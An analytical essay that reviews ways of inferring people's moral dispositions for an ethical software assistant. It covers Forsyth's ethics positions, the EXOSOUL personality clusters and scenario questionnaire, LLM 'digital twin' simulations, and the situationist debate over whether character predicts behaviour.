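EXOSOUL's researchers took the moral part of their questionnaire from Ethics Position Theory, which the psychologist Donelson Forsyth introduced in 1980. The theory describes people by two dimensions. *Idealism* is how much a person cares about avoiding harm to others. High scorers think nobody should do anything that could harm an innocent person, while low scorers think some harm is unavoidable. *Relativism* is how sceptical a person is of universal moral rules. High scorers think that what is ethical varies between situations and societies. Splitting each dimension into high and low gives four types.

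| | Low relativism | High relativism |
|---|---|---|
| High idealism | *Absolutist*: relies on moral rules and tries to harm nobody | *Situationist*: tries to harm nobody but distrusts fixed rules |
| Low idealism | *Exceptionist*: accepts the rules but allows exceptions when the benefits outweigh the harm | *Subjectivist*: neither relies on rules nor puts avoiding harm first |

The types differ more clearly in their reasons than in what they would do. Suppose the office forbids swaps and the man in the wheelchair is in pain. A situationist would probably swap anyway. An exceptionist might too, if the benefit seemed large enough, and an absolutist would be torn between following the rule and helping the man.

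*Individual differences in ethics positions* (O'Boyle and Forsyth, 2021) shortened the questionnaire to ten statements. It assigned types by splitting a large, mostly American sample at its median scores, which were 3.6 for idealism and 3.1 for relativism. A person's type therefore depends on who else took the test. *German validation of three ethics questionnaires* (Teichmann, Melchior and Kosteletos, 2025) gave the same statements to 263 German speakers and found medians of 4.0 and 3.2. Someone who scores 3.8 on idealism and 3.0 on relativism is an absolutist by the first medians and an exceptionist by the second. In the German sample, 69 people scored exactly on a median and so had no type.

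O'Boyle and Forsyth also looked for natural groups. An algorithm that grouped people by their two scores identified four clusters, which matched the median split for 89% of people. This match doesn't show that any gaps separate the types, because the two scores were almost uncorrelated, and cutting a single round cloud of points into four compact pieces would also give something close to four quarters.

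The better evidence for types is that the combination of scores carries some information of its own. Exceptionists, for instance, valued loyalty, authority and sanctity more than any other type did. Even so, O'Boyle and Forsyth call the support for types suggestive but "not altogether compelling". Three decades earlier, in *Personal Moral Philosophies and Moral Choice*, Forsyth and Nye (1990) had warned that sorting people into types assumes divisions between them that may not exist, and had worked with the two dimensions instead.

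### Harm, duty and consequences

Researchers disagree about how the two dimensions correspond to the two best-known kinds of moral theory. Alfieri and colleagues (2022) base idealism on deontology, which judges acts by norms, and relativism on teleology, which judges acts by their consequences. O'Boyle and Forsyth instead link idealism to outcomes and relativism to principles.

Relativism is a particularly bad measure of concern for consequences. Someone who doubts that moral rules hold everywhere might ignore consequences and follow her feelings or local customs instead. And the exceptionist, the type that Forsyth considered closest to utilitarianism, scores low on relativism.

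Teichmann and colleagues could check the pairing directly because their participants also completed scales of deontology and utilitarianism. Idealism had a correlation of 0.48 with deontology and −0.01 with utilitarianism. Relativism was unrelated to either, with correlations of −0.05 and 0.05. These results give some support to the 2022 paper's link between idealism and duty, but none to its link between relativism and consequences.

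The support for idealism makes sense given how the statements are worded. "Nobody should do anything that could harm an innocent person" is a norm about avoiding a bad result. Marta could agree with it because she believes in an unbreakable rule or because she cares what happens to the victim, and she would get the same score either way.

### What idealists did when asked to lie

Idealism and relativism scores predict answers to other moral questionnaires fairly well. In O'Boyle and Forsyth's data, idealism correlated at 0.53 with concern about harm on a different test. Conduct is harder to predict. Forsyth and Nye describe an earlier experiment in which the experimenter left students alone with an answer key, and 36% cheated. In another, an accomplice pressed students to cheat, and 83% did. Neither idealism nor relativism predicted who would give in.

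Forsyth and Nye then tried a different test with 112 students, classing them as high or low on each dimension according to whether they scored above or below the median. Each student watched a recording that seemed live of a young man doing well on an intelligence test. The experimenter asked the student to tell the young man that his IQ was only about 80 and that he would probably not graduate. The experimenter called this "a lie" to some students and "feedback" to others. Half the students expected three dollars for doing it, and the other half heard that the bad news would probably improve the young man's grades.

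About 70% of the students agreed. Among high idealists, 78.6% agreed, compared with 62.5% of low idealists, so the students who objected more strongly to harming others were more willing to hurt a stranger. A designer who used idealism to predict refusals would have done worse than one who ignored it. The circumstances made a larger difference. Half the students agreed when the experimenter described the task as lying and offered money, compared with about three-quarters in the other conditions.

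Forsyth and Nye consider whether the idealists were hypocrites, but they note that many students said they wanted to help the experimenter. If that was their reason, the idealists acted out of concern for the experimenter rather than for the person they were about to insult. A profile that lists "avoids harming others" does not show whom someone will put first when two people want different things.

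The difference between high and low idealists was barely statistically significant, and each student made a single choice under pressure from someone in authority. A disposition might show more clearly over many choices, but an assistant also has to make single choices, often in circumstances the user didn't arrange.

### The EXOSOUL clusters

Alfieri and colleagues added personality to Forsyth's two dimensions. They recruited 330 students from the University of L'Aquila, removed 13 with extreme scores, and analysed the remaining 317, whose average age was 20.5. The students completed an online questionnaire with seven scales:

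- idealism and relativism, from the ten-statement version of Forsyth's test;
- honesty-humility, such as refusing to flatter people to get a raise;
- conscientiousness, such as planning ahead;
- Machiavellianism, such as manipulating others to get one's way;
- narcissism, such as wanting admiration;
- normativism, a worldview that derives values from external norms, such as the belief that a government's most important duty is to maintain law and order.

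In the same questionnaire, the students reported how often they violated other people's privacy online, for example by using a friend's photo without permission. They also reported how often they infringed copyright, for example by using unlicensed software, and how often they took precautions online, such as reading a website's privacy policy before registering.

The researchers then grouped the students by their scores on the seven scales, leaving out the online behaviour. The algorithm produced two clusters. The 210 students in the larger one scored higher on idealism, honesty-humility and conscientiousness, and the researchers named them "virtuous". The other 107, the "opportunists", scored higher on relativism, Machiavellianism and narcissism. The clusters did not differ in normativism.

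The clusters were not very distinct. Their *silhouette*, a measure of separation with a maximum of 1, was 0.3, which Alfieri and colleagues consider acceptable. This means that a student's answers were on average roughly 30% closer to those of her own cluster than to those of the other.

They also ran the algorithm with four clusters, to match Forsyth's four types. It sorted the students into 86 "legalists", 79 "sensible" students, 77 opportunists and 75 virtuous students, with a silhouette score of 0.2. These clusters do not really match Forsyth's types. Despite their name, the legalists were as sceptical of universal moral rules as the opportunists, and they were the least conscientious of the four groups.

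With two clusters, the virtuous students reported fewer privacy violations, fewer copyright infringements and more caution than the opportunists. With four clusters, the opportunists again reported the most violations and infringements, but the other three groups did not differ on privacy violations. The only clear difference in caution was between the virtuous students and the opportunists.

### How much the clusters predict

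The paper's most impressive result is that discriminant analysis, a statistical test, used students' seven scores to assign 98.1% of them to the correct one of two clusters. The test was cross-validated, so it classified each student using a rule fitted to the others. But those same seven scores defined the clusters. This is like dividing people into "large" and "small" by height and weight, then showing that height and weight predict who is large. The percentage would be high even if the division were arbitrary, and it does not measure how anyone behaves.

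Alfieri and colleagues do not report how much of the variation in behaviour the clusters explain, but their *F* values, which compare the variation between clusters with the variation within them, are enough to calculate it. The share explained is *F* × *a* / (*F* × *a* + *b*), where *a* is the number of clusters minus one and *b* is the number of students minus the number of clusters. For privacy violations and two clusters, *F* is 26.09, so the clusters explain 26.09 / (26.09 + 315), or 7.6%, of the variation.

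| Self-reported behaviour | Explained by two clusters (arithmetic) | Explained by four clusters (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| Copyright infringement | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Caution | 2.0% | 3.5% |

More than 90% of the variation remains within the clusters, and doubling the number of types barely helps. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen opportunist will report more privacy violations than a randomly chosen virtuous student about two-thirds of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The virtuous student will score higher on caution about 58% of the time.

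The short behaviour scales were not very reliable, which makes the link look weaker than it is. Correcting for their reported reliability raises the shares to about 12%, 13% and 3%.

Another problem, which works in the opposite direction, is that the students reported their own behaviour in the same sitting as their personality. A student who admits that she manipulates people may simply be more willing than others to admit to using pirated software. This matters because the two clusters differ mainly in such admissions. By the same arithmetic, cluster membership accounts for 49% of the variation in honesty-humility, 45% in narcissism and 36% in Machiavellianism, but only 12% in idealism and 6% in relativism, so the "ethical profile" captures little of the students' moral outlook.

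In 2022, Costanza Alfieri and colleagues called their findings "very promising" and expected the profiles to be fairly stable, because personality changes slowly. In 2023, Alfieri and entirely different co-authors abandoned the method, citing its poor predictive power. They concluded that labels such as "idealistic" or "Machiavellian" are neither necessary nor sufficient to determine how someone will act in specific circumstances. They also objected that assigning people a predetermined moral profile judges them, which a tool meant to serve its users should avoid.

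The "neither necessary nor sufficient" objection sets too strict a standard, since no measure of personality would meet it. A weak prediction can still be a reasonable starting point if the user can easily correct it. But the predictions in the 2022 results are too weak to justify acting on someone's behalf, and the objection about judgement weakens the case further. An assistant that classifies Marta as an "opportunist" and treats her accordingly will often be wrong, and she would have good reason to resent it.

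### Simulating a person from survey answers

Language models have revived the idea of predicting a person from a general questionnaire, but without assigning the person a type. A developer gives the model one person's survey answers and asks it to respond as that person would. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, August 2026) did this for 480 people in 12 countries who had taken the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on subjects such as religion, politics, migration and ethics.

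Their system uses 14 "expert agents", copies of a language model instructed to read the answers as a sociologist would. One summarises the person's demographic details, and each of the other 13 summarises one area of values. The combined summaries become a profile, and a model with this profile in its prompt answers questions in the person's place.

When the simulated people retook the survey, 90.78% of their answers matched those of the real people. But the experts had written the profiles from the real people's answers, so the match mostly shows that the profiles preserved those answers. EXOSOUL's 98.1% figure has a more serious version of the same problem.

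In a much better test, Wang and colleagues hid one area of values at a time and asked the model to infer the answers from the rest of the profile. Accuracy fell to 57.4%, compared with 52.1% for an older method that lists a person's answers as plain statements. The scoring was lenient because a prediction counted as correct if it was in the same range as the real answer. The system ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is no longer a leading model, so a newer one might do better.

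Accuracy on ethical questions was higher, at 67.3%, but that does not necessarily mean the model could infer each person's ethics. Wang and colleagues found that answers are easiest to predict in areas where people largely agree, such as ethics. If nine people in ten say that stealing is never justifiable, a model that gives this answer for everyone will be 90% accurate without identifying who disagrees.

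Whether similar projects sound successful or disappointing depends partly on whether they are judged by accuracy or by correlation. A model can gain accuracy by knowing what most people say, but correlation depends on knowing how one person differs from another. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports that "digital twins", language models given a real person's answers to more than 500 questions, predicted further answers 87% as accurately as people did when they answered again themselves. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested twins built from a similar number of answers on 164 outcomes in 19 studies. The average correlation between a twin's responses and the person's own was only 0.20, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without personal information. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly finds that models predicting personality scores often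 stay close to the population average, so a low average error is not evidence that they have captured the individual.

Most of these tests also compare answers with other answers. Wang and colleagues went beyond the survey by having eight simulated people debate topics such as whether to accept newcomers. Two language models then scored how well each speaker's statements fitted the profile, and human raters largely agreed with the scores. But the real respondents never took part in a debate, so the test measures whether the simulated speakers stay consistent with their profiles. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) trains a model partly on survey tasks such as predicting how justifiable a person thinks it is to cheat on taxes, which is different from predicting whether that person cheats.

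*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) is the most informative of these studies because it compares simulations with people's actual choices. Simulations built from surveys or interviews predicted personality test results very well, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.83. But they were no better than simulations built from demographic details at predicting choices about money in five economic games. The average error was 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the model had a person's full survey and interview or only their demographic details. Correlations were lower for simulations built from surveys and interviews (0.45 to 0.50) than for those built from demographics or a persona description (0.56 and 0.57).

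When participants played the games again, their new choices had a correlation of 0.90 with their old ones. Their behaviour was therefore consistent enough to predict, but what they had said about themselves did not help the model predict it.

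## Inferring dispositions from choices and the reasons given for them

Researchers can also use a questionnaire to ask people what they would do in particular cases, and why. Alfieri and colleagues took this approach in 2023, after giving up on personality clusters. Their questionnaire has thirteen short scenarios from life online and offline, each ending in a yes-or-no question. In one, a post office's queue machine breaks down just as the respondent is leaving. A messy line forms, and a clerk starts writing out numbers by hand. The respondent then answers whether they would stop and help.

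The respondent then rates how much each of four considerations weighed on the choice, from 1 ("very little") to 5 ("very much"):

- consequences for others;
- consequences for oneself;
- respect for the law;
- personal experience.

In the 2023 questionnaire, personal experience came third and the law fourth. The order above comes from the 2026 model by Donati and colleagues, who also widened "the law" to "social norms". Every set of four numbers below uses the 2026 order.

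The list combines two distinctions, between oneself and others and between consequences and rules. Laws are rules that come from society, while people work out their own principles from personal experience.

The questionnaire asks people for their reasons, unlike the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. Its designers inferred people's preferences from their choices alone. But people can make the same choice for different reasons, and those reasons help predict what they would do in other circumstances. Suppose Marta and Paolo both refuse to pick fruit in a private park, she because it is illegal and he because the owner might need it. If the law changed, Marta would pick the fruit and Paolo still wouldn't.

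### The pilot

Alfieri and colleagues tried the questionnaire in Italian on 122 people, of whom 88 finished it, taking 26 minutes on average. They had written some scenarios to bring out one particular consideration, and they checked whether people's ratings reflected this. The fruit scenario, in which respondents decide whether to enter a private park and steal fruit when the gate is open and nobody is around, was meant to bring out respect for the law. In another scenario, respondents decide whether to tell someone they know about a lie that damages that person's reputation.

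| Answer | People | Others | Oneself | Law | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would not steal the fruit | 76 | 3.42 | 3.76 | 4.04 | 4.01 |
| Would not tell the person about the lie | 14 | 3.86 | 4.36 | 1.71 | 4.43 |

In the fruit scenario, the 86% of people who said no gave the law the highest average rating, but it was only 0.03 above personal experience, and individual ratings typically differed from the average by more than a point. In the lie scenario, Alfieri and colleagues conclude that the 16% who would stay silent were worried about consequences for themselves. None of these 14 people rated that consideration below 3, which supports the conclusion, but they rated personal experience even higher. The best evidence that the ratings mean something is that the law's average fell from 4.04 to 1.71 between the two scenarios, so people evidently read the questions and answered them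 differently.

The average rating for personal experience varied little. It was 4.23 among people who would not alter their exam grades online, 4.11 among those who would urge a roommate to save water during rationing, and 4.70 among the ten who would donate to Wikipedia. In the lie scenario, it was 4.43 for staying silent and 4.20 for telling (4.30 in the paper's text). Because personal experience weighed heavily whichever answer people gave, it can't explain why their answers differed.

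Alfieri and colleagues acknowledge this shortcoming. They had expected personal experience to matter to everyone, and they proposed replacing it with separate ratings of how gratifying the choice is and how it affects the person's social image. The 2026 model still uses personal experience.

### What a disposition is

Donati and colleagues want to infer dispositions from such answers. On the simplest definition, someone has a disposition to do M in circumstances S if and only if they would do M if S came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls this the simple conditional analysis. A glass is fragile because it would break if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does. Similarly, Marta can be disposed to give up her slot in the queue although she has never had the chance.

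Philosophers have found three kinds of case in which the disposition is present but the conditional is false, or the conditional is true but the disposition is absent. Their usual examples involve glasses and wires, but each kind has a moral counterpart.

A *mask* stops a disposition from showing. A fragile glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it would not break if struck. John Doris's *Character and Consistency* (2002) describes a man whose crippling shyness always prevents him from showing his friendliness. Marta might be generous but too shy to speak to a stranger in a waiting room. She would then not offer the man her slot, but her friends could still rightly call her generous.

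A *fink* is something that creates or removes a disposition at the moment it is needed. The standard example is a dead wire connected to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, so it wrongly counts as live under the definition. A timid man may be like this if the sight of someone drowning makes him brave. He is not brave while sitting at home, but he would dive in. A fink can also remove a disposition, as when gaining sole control of the money makes an honest treasurer dishonest.

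A *mimicker* produces the behaviour typical of a disposition when the disposition itself is absent. For example, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break if struck near someone who hates the sound so much that he tears the dish apart. Similarly, a selfish employee can seem generous because he gives up his place in a queue whenever his manager is watching. An assistant that learned from those occasions would give up his place even when the manager was away.

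One defence of the definition is to include the presence or absence of interference in the circumstances. On this view, the packed glass has no disposition to break when struck, only a disposition to break when struck *without packing*. Donati and colleagues use a version of this defence by assuming that S already includes every relevant enabling condition.

This is hard to arrange, because a designer can list only the conditions she has thought of, and Marta's shyness may not be among them. Adding conditions can also make a rule more accurate but less useful. It may be true that Marta gives way to people in pain on quiet mornings when nobody has just been rude to her, but that rule will rarely apply. The philosophers Manley and Wasserman, whom Donati and colleagues cite for the strategy, object to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they call the difficulty the problem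 of "Achilles' heels". A solid block of concrete with one weak spot might shatter if tapped at the right angle, but that doesn't make it fragile. Similarly, most honest people would lie in some sufficiently strange situation.

### From an answer to a stored rule

*On Representing Humans’ Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the model. That version left its hardest step to an "oracle", a function not yet built that would decide whether a person's reasons explained their answer. If someone said they would steal the fruit but gave the law a high rating, the oracle would reject the answer. If they gave the law a low rating, the software would record the person as "law defying".

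Donati and colleagues replaced the oracle with a formula in 2026, and the label with numbers. The model works as follows:

1. A designer describes the *world setting* as a list of features that are true or false. For the fruit scenario, these are private property, nobody observing, access control present, access control not activated, and a desirable object.
2. The designer describes each available action with four numbers from 1 to 5. Taking a fruit is (1, 4, 1, 3), because it does little for others, benefits the taker, breaks a norm and has some basis in experience. Leaving the fruit is (5, 2, 5, 4).
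3. The user chooses an action and gives her own four ratings, which Donati and colleagues call her *justification*.
4. The software compares the justification with the designer's description of the chosen action. If the two are similar enough, the answer is *consistent*. Otherwise the software stores nothing.
5. From a consistent answer, the software stores a disposition: in this setting, given these two descriptions to choose from, the user picks this one.
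6. In a new situation, the software describes the setting and the actions in the same way and looks for a stored disposition that applies.

An action's numbers depend on the setting. If the park were public, for example, the norms number for taking a fruit might rise from 1 to 3.

Donati and colleagues suggest the Ruzicka index for the comparison in step 4. It compares two sets of numbers position by position and divides the sum of the smaller numbers by the sum of the larger ones, so identical sets score 1.

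In the paper's example, a user takes the fruit and justifies it with (1, 5, 1, 5).

| | Others | Oneself | Norms | Experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's justification | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | |
| Designer's description of taking the fruit | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | |
| Smaller number | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Larger number | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 12 |

The similarity is 9/12, or 0.75. This is above the example's threshold of 0.7, so the answer is consistent and the software stores the disposition. If the user had given the same reasons for *leaving* the fruit, the software would have used (5, 2, 5, 4) for the comparison. The smaller numbers would then add up to 8 and the larger ones to 20, giving a similarity of 0.4, and the software would have discarded the answer.

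The stored disposition mentions neither fruit nor taking, and this abstraction should let it apply to situations the user has never met. It can also extend the disposition to acts very different from picking fruit. An unlocked bicycle in an empty private yard fits the same five features, since it is a desirable object on private property with an access control that nobody has activated. Taking it would presumably score 1 for others and 1 for norms, the same as taking a pear, so the scale can't show that stealing a bicycle is worse. Built-in legal limits might prevent the theft, but not the many acts that are more serious than taking a pear and less serious than stealing a bicycle.

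### Trying the formula by hand

The 2026 paper reports no data, and its numbers are illustrations. The following scores, calculated from the paper's descriptions, show what its formula would do with other answers.

Suppose someone takes the fruit for a hungry neighbour. Her justification might be (5, 1, 1, 2), with high concern for others and hardly any for herself. Compared with the designer's (1, 4, 1, 3), this scores 5/13, or 0.38, and the software discards it. She has expressed a clear moral view, but it doesn't count because the designer has decided that taking fruit is selfish.

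Donati and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They treat the designer's descriptions as objective only "for simplicity of presentation" and say that people could use individual descriptions instead. That would solve the problem for the neighbour's friend, but she would have to describe every action in every setting herself, or the software would have to guess how she sees them, which is much of what it was supposed to infer.

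The designer's view can also differ from most people's. The description of leaving the fruit rates consequences for oneself at 2, but the 76 pilot participants who would leave it rated them 3.76 on average. The comparison is rough because the 2026 paper changed "steal some" to "grab one", but it suggests that designers should collect ratings before writing descriptions.

Someone who isn't paying attention might enter 4 for everything. Her answer scores 14/18, or 0.78, and passes if she leaves the fruit, but it scores 9/16, or 0.56, and fails if she takes it. The formula is meant to filter out answers that don't make sense, but here the same careless ratings pass or fail depending on which button she pressed.

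The problem is clearer in Marta's queue. Donati and colleagues describe swapping places with the man in the wheelchair as (4, 4, 4, 5) and doing nothing as (4, 4, 2, 2). The similarity between these two opposite actions is 12/17, or 0.706. With the threshold from the fruit example, Marta could refuse to swap, give reasons that exactly match the designer's description of *swapping*, and still count as consistent. Raising the threshold to 0.72 would prevent this and still accept the fruit answer, but raising it to 0.8 would reject both.

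Including the personal experience rating makes the filter worse at distinguishing between the two choices. With it, the fruit-taker's justification scores 0.75 against taking the fruit and 0.4 against leaving it. Without it, the scores would be 0.86 and 0.27. Alfieri and colleagues also learned little from this rating in their pilot.

Discarding doubtful answers is still better than storing them, and Donati and colleagues note that designers can adjust the threshold. They could accept every answer, or only perfectly justified ones (although the formula as written would then reject even a perfect match, because it requires a similarity greater than 1). But whatever the threshold, people who see situations as the designer does will have fuller profiles than people who don't. People with unusual moral views would probably get the emptiest profiles, even though they have the most to gain from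 software that models their views.

The four numbers also don't measure virtue. Marta might give up her slot because she is kind or because she likes people to think she is. A high rating for consequences for herself could be a sign of the second motive, but it could equally mean that the swap would make her miss a train. The social-image rating that Alfieri and colleagues proposed would have helped. Donati and colleagues reply that a richer description of each case makes it harder to generalise to other cases, and that designers can change the considerations without changing the rest of the model. Both points are fair, but neither helps a designer decide which considerations to choose.

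### The missing rule for new cases

If a new situation matches a stored one exactly, the software applies the stored disposition. Exact matches will be rare, and Donati and colleagues list options for other situations without choosing between them. The software could do nothing or pick an action at random. It could also use a disposition from the stored situation that differs in the fewest features, or one that involved similar actions.

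They leave this open "in the interest of generality", so that designers or users can decide what suits them. They also plan to use inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, so that software can work out its own rule from a person's stored dispositions. Leaving the rule for new cases open is reasonable for a general framework, but the predictions depend on that rule, and a framework that allows both doing nothing and acting at random doesn't predict anything that Marta could prove wrong.

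The 2024 version did have such a rule. Its designers sorted scenarios into 16 categories by which of the four considerations each one tested, and applied a preference found in one scenario to all the others in its category. It was probably wise to drop this rule, because it would extend someone's decision about the fruit to any other scenario that tested only respect for the law, from jaywalking to tax returns.

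Counting differences between settings is more flexible, but it treats all features alike. "Nobody observing" would count exactly as much as "private property", even though it matters enormously to some people and not at all to others. Donati and colleagues describe a version of the fruit scenario in which some of the fruit is already lying on the ground, and they suggest that seeing it go to waste might change some people's answers from no to yes. The software would treat the two settings as very similar, even though the one extra feature could reverse the choice.

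A person's choice can also depend on which other actions are available. Someone may choose an apple from an apple, a peach and a pear, but a peach when there is no pear. Donati and colleagues deliberately allow for such *menu effects*, which many theories of rational choice rule out. Marta might refuse to swap when her only alternative is to keep her slot, but gladly ask the clerk to see the man next when that is an option. The model can store both choices without contradiction, but it can't infer one from the other.

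### Does character carry over?

Any rule for new cases depends on the assumption that people behave consistently in similar situations. Donati and colleagues admit that this may be false but argue that, without evidence to the contrary, people tend to regard a helpful person as helpful even after some selfish acts, and to presume that something interfered with the person's natural disposition.

Masks make this presumption coherent but also dangerously hard to refute. If Marta turned down ten requests to swap, the software could attribute every refusal to interference and still call her generous. Doris has a better rule. He accepts that it may be hard to settle whether a permanently shy man is really friendly, but he puts the burden of proof on whoever says that he is. An assistant should meet the same burden before giving away someone's slot.

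There is also a good deal of evidence to the contrary. *Moral Lessons from Psychology* (Ahlenius, 2020) recounts how Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May followed schoolchildren for several years in the 1920s and recorded when they were honest and when they deceived. Knowing that a boy had not cheated on an exam barely helped predict whether he would be honest in another situation. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was not an "inner entity" but "a function of the situation".

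Doris built a philosophical argument on findings of this kind. On his account, someone with a trait may have occasional lapses, but the probability that they will act accordingly in the relevant circumstances is markedly above chance. He argues against a view he calls *globalism*, which holds that traits show themselves reliably in very different situations (consistency) and in repetitions of similar ones (stability), and that someone with one good trait is more likely to have others (evaluative integration). Doris and his fellow critic Gilbert Harman mainly attack consistency. Their *situationist* argument is that careful observation has not found people acting consistently across situations, as it would if robust traits largely governed behaviour.

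In one experiment behind the argument, described by Ahlenius, a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Of the 16 who had just found a dime in the coin slot, 14 helped her, but only one of the 25 who had not found a dime did. In another experiment, 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary each walked past a man who was slumped against a wall, coughing and groaning. Among those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. Whether they were on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan made no difference.

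This should worry the designer of an ethical profile less than the percentages suggest. Alfano's *A plague on both your houses* points out that the most troubling effects, those in which a trivial detail outweighs personality, have replicated poorly or not at all. Ahlenius goes further and writes that the research programme behind the situationist challenge has "all but collapsed".

The design of the experiments also limits what they can show about individuals. Because each seminary student passed the man only once, the results can't show whether the few who stopped despite being late would also stop the following week. They show that being in a hurry makes people less helpful in general, but individuals could still differ reliably from one another even if haste made all of them less helpful. In *Character, Consistency, and Classification*, Webber traces part of the philosophical dispute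 to a confusion of this sort, because Doris and his critic Gopal Sreenivasan mean different things by "cross-situational consistency".

Hartshorne and May's study is more of a problem for profiling, because they observed the same children in different situations. Its results don't depend on whether finding a coin changes how people behave, and they bear directly on whether a person's behaviour in one situation predicts their behaviour in another, which an assistant needs to know.

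### Replies from the defenders of character

Defenders of virtue ethics, which puts good character at the centre of morality, have mostly replied that the psychologists tested the wrong thing. *An Aristotelian critique of situationism* calls this the "anti-behaviouristic objection" and defends a version of it. In Julia Annas's version, which Ahlenius discusses, a virtue works through a person's practical reasoning and responds intelligently to each situation, unlike a habit that produces the same act everywhere. An honest person, for example, can keep quiet when the truth would be cruel. Rosalind Hursthouse similarly argues that a virtue includes emotions, values and perceptions as well as acts, so experiments on single acts are irrelevant to it.

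Ahlenius replies that this doesn't explain the experiments away. Intelligent flexibility might justify treating two situations differently when they differ in a relevant way, but finding a dime hardly seems to affect whether a stranger needs help. He also asks how Hursthouse can know that people have virtues if no observation could show that they don't.

Annas also replies that virtue is a difficult skill and therefore rare, as Aristotle also thought, so we should not expect to find much of it in experiments on ordinary people. Ahlenius finds this reply more convincing. It may save virtue ethics, but it does not help EXOSOUL, whose users will be ordinary people.

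The objection that behaviour isn't everything is more useful to EXOSOUL, because acts that look inconsistent may follow from consistent reasons. A child whose only reason not to cheat is fear of getting caught will behave well in a supervised exam and badly at home. Someone who knows his reason could predict both, even though his behaviour alone would seem unpredictable. If such cases are common, the four ratings might carry over between situations better than the choices do. This would require people to give their real reasons, which is a separate problem.

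Psychologists have tended to defend traits by looking at averages. In an influential 2001 study by William Fleeson, people reported several times a day, over two or three weeks, how they were behaving at that moment. Each person's behaviour varied widely from hour to hour, but their average was stable from one week to the next. On this account, an outgoing person acts in an outgoing way more often than most people, though not all the time. Fleeson relied on self-reports and studied general personality rather than morals, but the idea extends naturally to generosity or honesty.

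Ahlenius recommends something similar for virtue ethics. His example is Josephine, who has arranged to give part of her income to a malaria charity every month. Her helpfulness towards strangers in the street probably depends on her mood, like everyone else's, but her standing decision doesn't. Doris objects that people also want to understand single acts, and that virtue ethicists themselves promise more than good behaviour on average. The objection has force for software too. If Marta gives way in seven cases out of ten, an assistant can't use that average to predict which three she would refuse. A standing instruction like Josephine's is much safer for an assistant to carry out, since it requires no inference about her character.

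Doris and Harman still accept stable dispositions within a narrow range, such as being talkative in class or helpful to family members. Donati and colleagues write about courage and generosity, but narrow dispositions fit their model better, because it stores each disposition with the setting in which the software found it. An assistant could reasonably infer that Marta gives way to people in pain at public offices. It should be much more reluctant to conclude that she is generous and to act on that conclusion when someone asks her for money.

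Doris also advises asking about *diagnostic* situations, which make the behaviour difficult enough for people to differ. We learn little about someone from seeing them be sociable at a party where nearly everyone is. Some of the EXOSOUL scenarios are weak by this standard. In the pilot, 83 of the 88 respondents would not alter their exam grades, so a "no" barely distinguishes one person from another. A "yes" would be more informative, but at most five people gave it. Scenarios that divide people more evenly would provide more information about each of them in the same 26 minutes.

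Researchers could also use the questionnaire to test whether people's moral dispositions carry over from one scenario to another. They could predict each person's answer to one of the thirteen scenarios from the other twelve, first using only the choices and then adding the ratings. If the ratings improved the predictions, asking for reasons would be worth the extra time. Neither Alfieri and colleagues nor Donati and colleagues report such a test.

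## Why one act can follow a norm, serve an outcome and express a virtue

In the EXOSOUL questionnaire, people rate consequences, norms and personal experience separately. The ratings are only as good as people's ability to tell these considerations apart, which is hard even in a simple case.

Suppose Marta has a photograph of her friend Elena asleep on a sofa at a party, holding a bottle. When her phone prompts her to post it, she taps "no". She may be thinking of the harm it could do if Elena's employer saw it. She may believe that nobody should post a picture like that without the person's consent. Or she may just feel that posting it would be disloyal to a friend. The first reason is consequentialist, the second appeals to a norm and the third to a virtue, but the phone records the same tap in each case.

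### Changing one fact at a time

An obvious way to find out which reason moved Marta is to change the case and see whether she changes her mind.

| Change | Harm | Lack of consent | Disloyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena agrees to the post | Probably smaller, since she knows her own employer | No longer an objection | Mostly gone, and refusing may even seem prim |
| Nobody could recognise her | Mostly gone, apart from any hurt to Elena | Weaker, since the picture no longer exposes her | Weaker, though Marta is still making fun of a friend |
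| Elena would never find out | No hurt feelings, but the employer could still see it | Stronger, if anything, since she can't object or ask Marta to remove it | Stronger, since Marta is acting behind her back |

Every change affects all three considerations. If Elena would never find out, one kind of harm disappears while the other two objections grow.

Invented numbers show how this could mislead a designer. Suppose Marta's reluctance to post is 13, the sum of 4 for harm, 5 for lack of consent and 4 for disloyalty. Once Elena agrees, the scores fall to 2, 0 and 1, a total of 3. Consent accounts for only half of this 10-point drop. A designer who recorded only that Elena had agreed would credit consent with the whole drop and give it twice the weight it has.

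The designer could try to keep the harm constant by having Elena agree without knowing that her employer follows Marta's account. The harm is then as likely as before, but Elena's consent is doubtful because she didn't know what she was agreeing to.

### Plurality, overlap and dependence

Three claims are easy to confuse here, and some cause more problems than others for a model that scores each consideration separately.

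*Plurality* is the claim that people use considerations of all three kinds: norms, outcomes and virtues. Hardly anyone denies it, and it is a problem only for a model with a single score. A model that adds together a separate score for each kind can account for it.

*Overlap* is the claim that one fact can belong under several headings. In *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, Kagan (1992) asks whether an invasion of privacy is itself a harm, as a bodily injury is. He thinks this dispute is partly about words, since a philosopher can always list a separate rule for each kind of setback. But he asks the same question about lying and about interfering with people for their own good. If these are also harms, the only general moral constraint may be the one against harming people.

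Overlap makes the scores hard to interpret. A designer who counts posting without consent as a harm and also scores consent separately counts the same fact twice. Another designer could give the same answers a high score for norms and a low one for harm. Both models might predict Marta's choices equally well, because the predictions depend only on the total score, but a reader would conclude from the first that she worries about outcomes and from the second that she follows rules.

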